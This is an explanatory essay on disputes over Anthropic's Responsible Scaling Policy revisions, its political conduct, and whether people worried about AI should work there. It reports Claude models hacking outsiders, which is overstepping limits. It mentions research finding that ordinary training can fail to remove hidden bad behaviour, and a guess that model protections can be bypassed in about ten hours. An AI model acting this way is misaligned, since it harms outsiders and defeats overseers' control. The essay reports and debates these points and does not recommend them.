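- Aysja Johnson criticised Karnofsky's defence on LessWrong. A reply that is apparently hers argues that people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the if-then structure that had made the policy worth having, and that some had based career decisions on it. Karnofsky answered that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom.
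- Rob Bensinger accuses Anthropic of lying to the public about the RSP and to its investors about the frontier. That requires intent, which the evidence so far does not establish.
- Samin stresses the smaller changes that came before version 3, and Anthropic's lobbying. He says the company obtained all or part of eight of the nine changes it wanted in SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and still did not formally support it.

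Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Karnofsky's candour and Habryka's trust in him are therefore weak evidence about Amodei, who was in charge throughout.

### Amodei's answer to Calvin

Amodei gave his fullest public defence in October 2026, after someone leaked a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft turned proposals the company had made for months into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this answered minor objections but not the central one. The bill would have overridden a good deal of state law, and he had doubted that it was clearly better than passing no bill.

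Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, was also dissatisfied, and listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was. Besides the four about speed, they were the bill, the new RSP, a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on the use of models inside the company, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic had blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back.

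Amodei first gave his own list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, which also included a clash with the US Department of War, support for chip export controls, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. He then turned to Calvin's list. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better, and took responsibility, but defended the RSP and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility.

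The delay of Mythos is among the more persuasive items on Amodei's list. Anthropic had the models in February but gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards. According to Constantin, Amodei wrote that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months. A company that cared only about winning would be unlikely to do that voluntarily. But Mowshowitz thinks that in several of the cases on the list, Anthropic was forced to act as it did by other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public. A decision that the company had to make anyway is weaker evidence of its motives.

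Most of the list is evidence that the leaders care about safety, not that they keep their word when it becomes inconvenient. Someone can be sincerely cautious and still treat every promise as a statement of current plans. The best evidence that they keep their word is the filters against biological weapons, because the RSP required them. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without a policy much like the RSP, since the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. Habryka doubts that the result would stop a serious attacker. In early 2026 he guessed that about ten hours of effort could get past the protections of basically any model, though he said he had spent only about five hours thinking about the subject.

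### Broken faith or reasonable revision?

An honest company will sometimes abandon a promise because it has learned that keeping it would do harm, but a dishonest company will give the same explanation. Looking at when the company made the change and whether it told the people relying on the promise can help tell the two apart, which is why Samin's account of the earlier revisions is useful.

| Original commitment in the RSP | Change | Notice |
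|---|---|---|
| Plan finances so that a pause is possible | Anthropic left it out of later versions | No announcement or changelog entry, according to Samin |
| Define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below | Anthropic removed it in October 2024 | A changelog entry in the next version |
| Protect ASL-3 models against theft by staff | Anthropic exempted staff with access to systems that process the model's weights in May 2025 | A week before it released the first ASL-3 model |
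| Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 | A public announcement and Karnofsky's long defence |

Anthropic was most open about the largest change, which counts in its favour. The May 2025 change looks worst, because the company relaxed a rule just before it would have applied. The reasons for version 3 also don't seem to have been new. Karnofsky himself says the poor prospects for regulation were "not a very recent update", so Anthropic could have corrected the public's impression much earlier.

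All four changes also loosened the rules. Correcting mistakes in a first draft should sometimes mean tightening the rules, so changes that all go in one direction suggest that commercial pressure plays a part. Version 3 added some duties, such as reporting on models that only Anthropic's staff can use. But it requires outside review only at a very high level of capability, although Karnofsky says the company wants to begin regular reviews much sooner.

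This record gives outsiders fair reason to believe that Anthropic's leaders want AI to go well, but much less reason to treat their statements about future conduct as binding. The LessWrong commenter who appears to work at Anthropic thought deliberate deception "extremely implausible" and worried more about biased beliefs, self-serving accounts that don't feel like deception to the people giving them, and ordinary incompetence. Samin agreed that this was closer to his view than a conspiracy was. Good intentions don't protect against any of these failures, so Samin wants governance that would work even if the leaders were not trustworthy. He doubts that Anthropic has it, partly because an unpublished agreement with investors may prevent the directors chosen by its Long-Term Benefit Trust from dismissing Amodei.

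The Risk Reports are a test of Karnofsky's claim that people report more honestly when bad news carries no automatic penalty. The early result is mixed, because METR found that the July models were low-risk but had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic would provide much stronger evidence for the claim if it reported that one of its own models was dangerous before outsiders did. Karnofsky also has a private document on when he thinks Anthropic should pause alone, and has said he may make a public version. If he does, outsiders will be able to compare it with what the company does when those circumstances arise.

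## Was it a mistake to support Anthropic, and should people worried about AI work there?

Habryka thinks effective altruists and rationalists gave up much of their ability to judge Anthropic by endorsing the company and filling its jobs. This complaint would hold even if Anthropic's leaders had kept every promise.

His argument starts with deference. In the spring 2026 quarrel on LessWrong, a commenter who appears to be Habryka called employment about the strongest common form of deference, but thought people who don't work at Anthropic deferred to it too. The commenter's example was Scott Alexander, who they thought was deferring to Anthropic heavily and treating it as a representative of EA.

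If that is right, the problem gets worse as the communities grow. More of their members go to Anthropic, the communities think better of the company, and the next person finds it easier to join. Habryka also believes that Anthropic speeds up the race, so on his view teaching people to worry about AI can bring the danger closer. In October 2022 he was already worried that much of this community-building, including a lot of his own work, was "net-negative for the world".

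Others have made the first part of this argument without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In *evhub's Shortform*, Evan Hubinger asked LessWrong readers what Anthropic should do differently. One worried that the company might be harming the field simply by hiring so many of the people in it. This reader wrote that people who join aren't doing anything unethical, but that a workplace influences them in ways that are hard to notice, however much they trust Dario Amodei.

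When told that Anthropic's leaders and most EAs think differently, the commenter who appears to be Habryka agreed that quite large groups of EAs disagree with the company, but thought that an influential cluster of EAs and Anthropic leaders shares an outlook. Neither side has good evidence on how much working at Anthropic changes people's views. People who take jobs there mostly liked the company beforehand, so working there may have little to do with their good opinion of it. But an employee who disagrees with the leaders about the size of the risk can still spend every day on the leaders' priorities.

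### Closing the Lightcone Offices

Habryka acted on a broader version of this doubt when he closed the Lightcone Offices, whose last day was 24 March 2023. Lightcone had opened them in August 2021 and estimated that 500 to 600 people used them, including guests and people who came for parties. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month.

He told the users that the offices were worth running only if the EA, rationalist and AI safety world was roughly on track, which he had come to doubt. He thought the offices were likely enough to be doing harm that he couldn't justify the effort and money, though he did not claim to know that they were. He thought that in many futures, "maybe even most", he would return to building for the community. He also suspected that some of his gloom was the unhappiness people often feel when their social circle becomes more professional.

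Some of his reasons were about candour. Several influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts or threaten their authors, including over posts that said OpenAI did not take alignment seriously. None of them had argued against the posts in public, and Habryka thought they were mostly worried about reputation.

The closure may not have changed much. One commenter understood that the organisations in the building had raised money for a new office within weeks, from the same pool of funders. Another asked why Lightcone was prioritising Lighthaven two years later, since it looked like a more lavish version of the same thing. A member of the team answered that Lightcone still believed in physical spaces but regretted investing in that particular community. Lighthaven was closer to an ongoing series of events for different groups, and didn't commit Lightcone to supporting one set of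 people for years.

Habryka is warmer about individuals than this history suggests. In an EA Forum exchange about Open Philanthropy, a commenter who appears to be Habryka expressed "huge respect" for many of its staff and similar feelings about many people at Anthropic. But the commenter added that getting a few things wrong can "easily flip the sign" of someone's impact, from good to harmful.

Other critics drew harsher conclusions from Habryka's words than he did. The EA Forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes his warning about Anthropic's plan and argues that 80,000 Hours should have been warning people about the safety jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic.

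### His arguments with Anthropic's staff

Hubinger said he would read every answer to his question but would probably not reply, to avoid revealing anything private. Someone, apparently Habryka, demanded that Anthropic clarify what it had promised about the frontier, appoint genuinely independent trustees, and call on policymakers to "stop, delay or hinder" the development of AGI.

The list also questioned whether Anthropic still honoured a scheme that matched employees' donations of shares three to one. Many outsiders had supported the company partly because they expected much of its equity to go to charity. Neel Nanda, the former employee, replied that he thought the change affected only later staff. The critic saw a close to 50% chance that it affected early employees too. Nanda said that would surprise him very much, since he had counted the match as part of his pay. Matching half of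 his shares three to one multiplied his equity by 2.5. Others then confirmed that anyone who had joined before about mid-2024 kept the old terms, while newer staff got a one-to-one match. The critic accepted the correction.

In another exchange, evhub defended Anthropic's deal to let US intelligence analysts use Claude through Palantir, a defence software company. He argued that the government is too important to shut out, and said that Anthropic had been "extremely forthright about this internally". A self-described "common critic of Anthropic", again apparently Habryka, mostly agreed, but worried a bit that working with the Department of Defense would cloud the company's thinking and make it less accountable.

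The longest argument began in August 2025, when Hubinger encouraged people to apply to the Anthropic Fellows programme, one of the company's main sources of safety recruits. A reader objected that two papers from the previous round were not about safety. One of them described a way to train models without human labels, which could make any model more capable. Someone replied that research is unpredictable, and that it was fine if a sixth of the projects turned out not to be about safety and another sixth advanced both safety and capabilities.

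The discussion then became an argument about motives because of the word "safetywashing", which means passing off other work as safety research. Habryka acknowledged that he had not looked at the papers, but argued that with billions of dollars at stake, people should be as suspicious of an AI company's safety research as they would be of "cigarette safety" research at a tobacco company. His opponent, who knew many of the authors, took this as a personal attack on them. The opponent pointed out that tobacco scientists have not usually spent years in a movement against smoking before taking the job, and that if the research were a sham, some true believers would have resigned and said so.

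Habryka answered that he had talked to people who had worked closely with Anthropic and would describe it that way, but had signed agreements that kept them quiet. He also said he meant research whose errors favour the company, usually without the researcher noticing, and had never meant conscious deceit. His opponent was surprised that the word could mean this. They clarified the definition but did not agree about the papers.

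Habryka's version is more believable than a deliberate sham but, as he admitted, much harder to test. Private testimony can't persuade people who have no way to hear it. Another commenter under Hubinger's posts suggested that outsiders could look at whether Anthropic's safety teams publish results that undermine the company's own plans, such as serious flaws in its methods for reading what happens inside a model, or proof that AI models make subtle mistakes when they do safety research. The commenter admired the work of Hubinger's team, which had found that ordinary training can fail to remove hidden bad behaviour, but said this finding had not threatened Anthropic's strategy because the company was already investing in other methods.

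### Safety jobs and capabilities jobs

Someone can think effective altruists and rationalists were wrong to endorse Anthropic and still take a job there, because an employee can contribute to one part of the company without vouching for all of it.

Habryka does not appear to have published advice on which jobs at Anthropic are acceptable. But he sees capabilities work as the company's contribution to the race, so anyone who shares his premises has little reason to do it. He has not ruled out safety work there in the same way. Although he rates some other kinds of work more highly, he asked Anthropic in his list of demands to let more outside researchers work with its internal models, as it had with Redwood Research. Such projects let people study frontier models without joining the company, but only as long as Anthropic gives them access.

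In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin told Anthropic's employees to "stop deferring to Dario on politics" and to ask whether the company's actions make sense given what they think its goals are. One view in the replies was that capabilities work at Anthropic is probably somewhat positive, but rarely the best option for someone worried about AI. This judgement is milder than Habryka's, but it still leads a person with good alternatives to decide against doing that work.

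The value of either kind of job also depends on who would do it otherwise. Suppose a researcher would do safety work worth 10 units a year at Anthropic, where the next applicant would do work worth 8. The researcher could instead do work worth 5 at a small non-profit that has no other candidate. Joining Anthropic then adds 2 units there and loses 5 at the non-profit, unless the applicant Anthropic turns down takes the non-profit job. The same reasoning makes a capabilities job less harmful than it looks, since the next applicant would have done most of the harm anyway.

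But this excuse weakens when many people use it. A company can easily replace one engineer who turns down a job, but it would struggle to replace 200 at once with people as good. So Habryka could be right that the communities' 200 or more recruits together made a large difference, even if each person's decision mattered little.

### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith made the most detailed public case for taking a safety job at Anthropic in a post published on 3 November 2025. His new job was to work on Claude's specification, a description of how Claude should behave, which Anthropic trains it to follow. He acknowledged an important objection to this work, that most of the danger comes from models that disobey their specification. But he thought a model could also cause a catastrophe while obeying a badly written one, and that his background in philosophy suited him to the problem.

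He believed that Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. A frontier company can do some things better than others can, such as demonstrating alarming behaviour in its own models or arguing credibly for regulation, and he judged that these outweighed Anthropic's effect on the race. He felt worse about the AI field when he imagined it without Anthropic.

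In a footnote, Carlsmith warned that anyone who tries this thought experiment should also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. This is very close to Habryka's objection, but Carlsmith doesn't work through it. He also chose not to explain how he compared the job with his alternatives. One critic on the EA Forum thought Carlsmith could do more as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator working towards an international treaty. Carlsmith's post therefore makes a better case that the job is defensible than that it was the best use of his time.

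He did not think his decision depended entirely on whether Anthropic does more good than harm. He wrote that, as a first approximation, people strengthen whatever their institution is already doing, but a particular person's work can push the other way. He cited Hubinger and Ethan Perez, another safety researcher at the company, as people he thought were right to work there.

Carlsmith conceded most of Habryka's argument about the concentration of talent. He called it "a real concern" that Anthropic may be absorbing too many of the people who work on safety, and listed groupthink, reluctance to criticise the company, and too much reliance on one organisation that might fail as risks. He saw some benefit in having many colleagues with the same focus, but said he was otherwise "mostly just biting the bullet".

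### Judgement, money and freedom to speak

Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to write before he started at Anthropic. The company must approve what he publishes about his own work there, but he may write about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He said he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if this arrangement stopped working. He immediately used this freedom to say that he sees a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence.

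This partly answers the worry about endorsement, since anyone who reads the post can see that it endorses little of the company's conduct. But most people will hear only that a respected writer on AI risk went to work at Anthropic.

A commenter raised the harder issue of money, asking why someone who would help shape Claude's character should own shares that could lose value if he recommended caution. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he would not casually turn down so much money, because he could donate it and because it would give him and his family security. He said he would accept the shares for now and reconsider later. Another commenter put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year.

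An Anthropic employee in the same discussion said that he almost never thought about his equity when making decisions, and that his social circle and fear of losing a prestigious job probably biased him more. A reader replied that people are often unaware of what influences them. Both could be right. The employee's answer supports Habryka's point about deference, because giving up shares would not reduce the influence of colleagues.

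Habryka gives little weight to the lack of public complaints from Anthropic's staff. He points out that people who knew how reckless FTX was said very little in public before it collapsed. The agreements that once bound former employees are another reason for caution. Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that when he left, he had not seriously considered that he could refuse to sign and walk away.

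Employees have spoken more freely in 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Afterwards, Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. So staff can say alarming things about AI and keep their jobs, although it is easier to name a large risk from the whole industry than to tell the public that one's own employer is making it worse.

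### The calls to leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice goes further than anything Habryka appears to have said to individuals, and it also covers Anthropic's rivals. If only the most worried people follow it, the companies will keep the staff who worry least. Whether that matters depends on how much the worried staff were able to change, which is where Carlsmith and Habryka disagree.

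The next month, Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Zarkesh describes joining in October 2024 to train Claude to use computers, later leading a team that built research infrastructure, and leaving about three months before the letter. One reason for leaving was that Zarkesh no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

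Zarkesh still thinks that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. In the letter, Zarkesh blames reasoning that comes naturally to such people. If they believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead seems altruistic, and compromises on safety that protect its lead become easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

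The letter describes the kind of deference Habryka has in mind, and Zarkesh doesn't seem hostile to the company. Zarkesh had reservations while still employed there, but became much more convinced of them after hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. Those conversations may have corrected a bias or introduced another, since people outside Anthropic influence each other too. The letter is also the experience of one person who worked on capabilities and infrastructure. A safety researcher might have seen more decisions go the other way.

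For someone with an offer from Anthropic, the answer turns on a few questions:

- **How much does extra time help?** If a few months of haste do little harm, a capabilities job may be acceptable. If each month matters, even a safety job has to make up for the help it gives the company in recruiting and reputation.
- **What would the job add, and what would go undone elsewhere?** A person who can start an organisation or explain AI risk to the public gives up more by joining than a specialist whose research requires frontier models.
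- **What would count as a reason to leave?** Samin asks the company's capabilities staff in which circumstances they would regret their work, and how they would find out that they were in them. Someone who writes the answer down before starting can later check whether the evidence changed or only the standard did.
- **Does the decision rest on a company policy?** Anthropic has already loosened its RSP several times, so a job that is worth taking only because of such a document may not stay worth having.
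- **Can the person afford to quit and to speak afterwards?** That means living on less than the salary, being ready to lose shares that have not vested, and reading any exit agreement as an offer that one can refuse.
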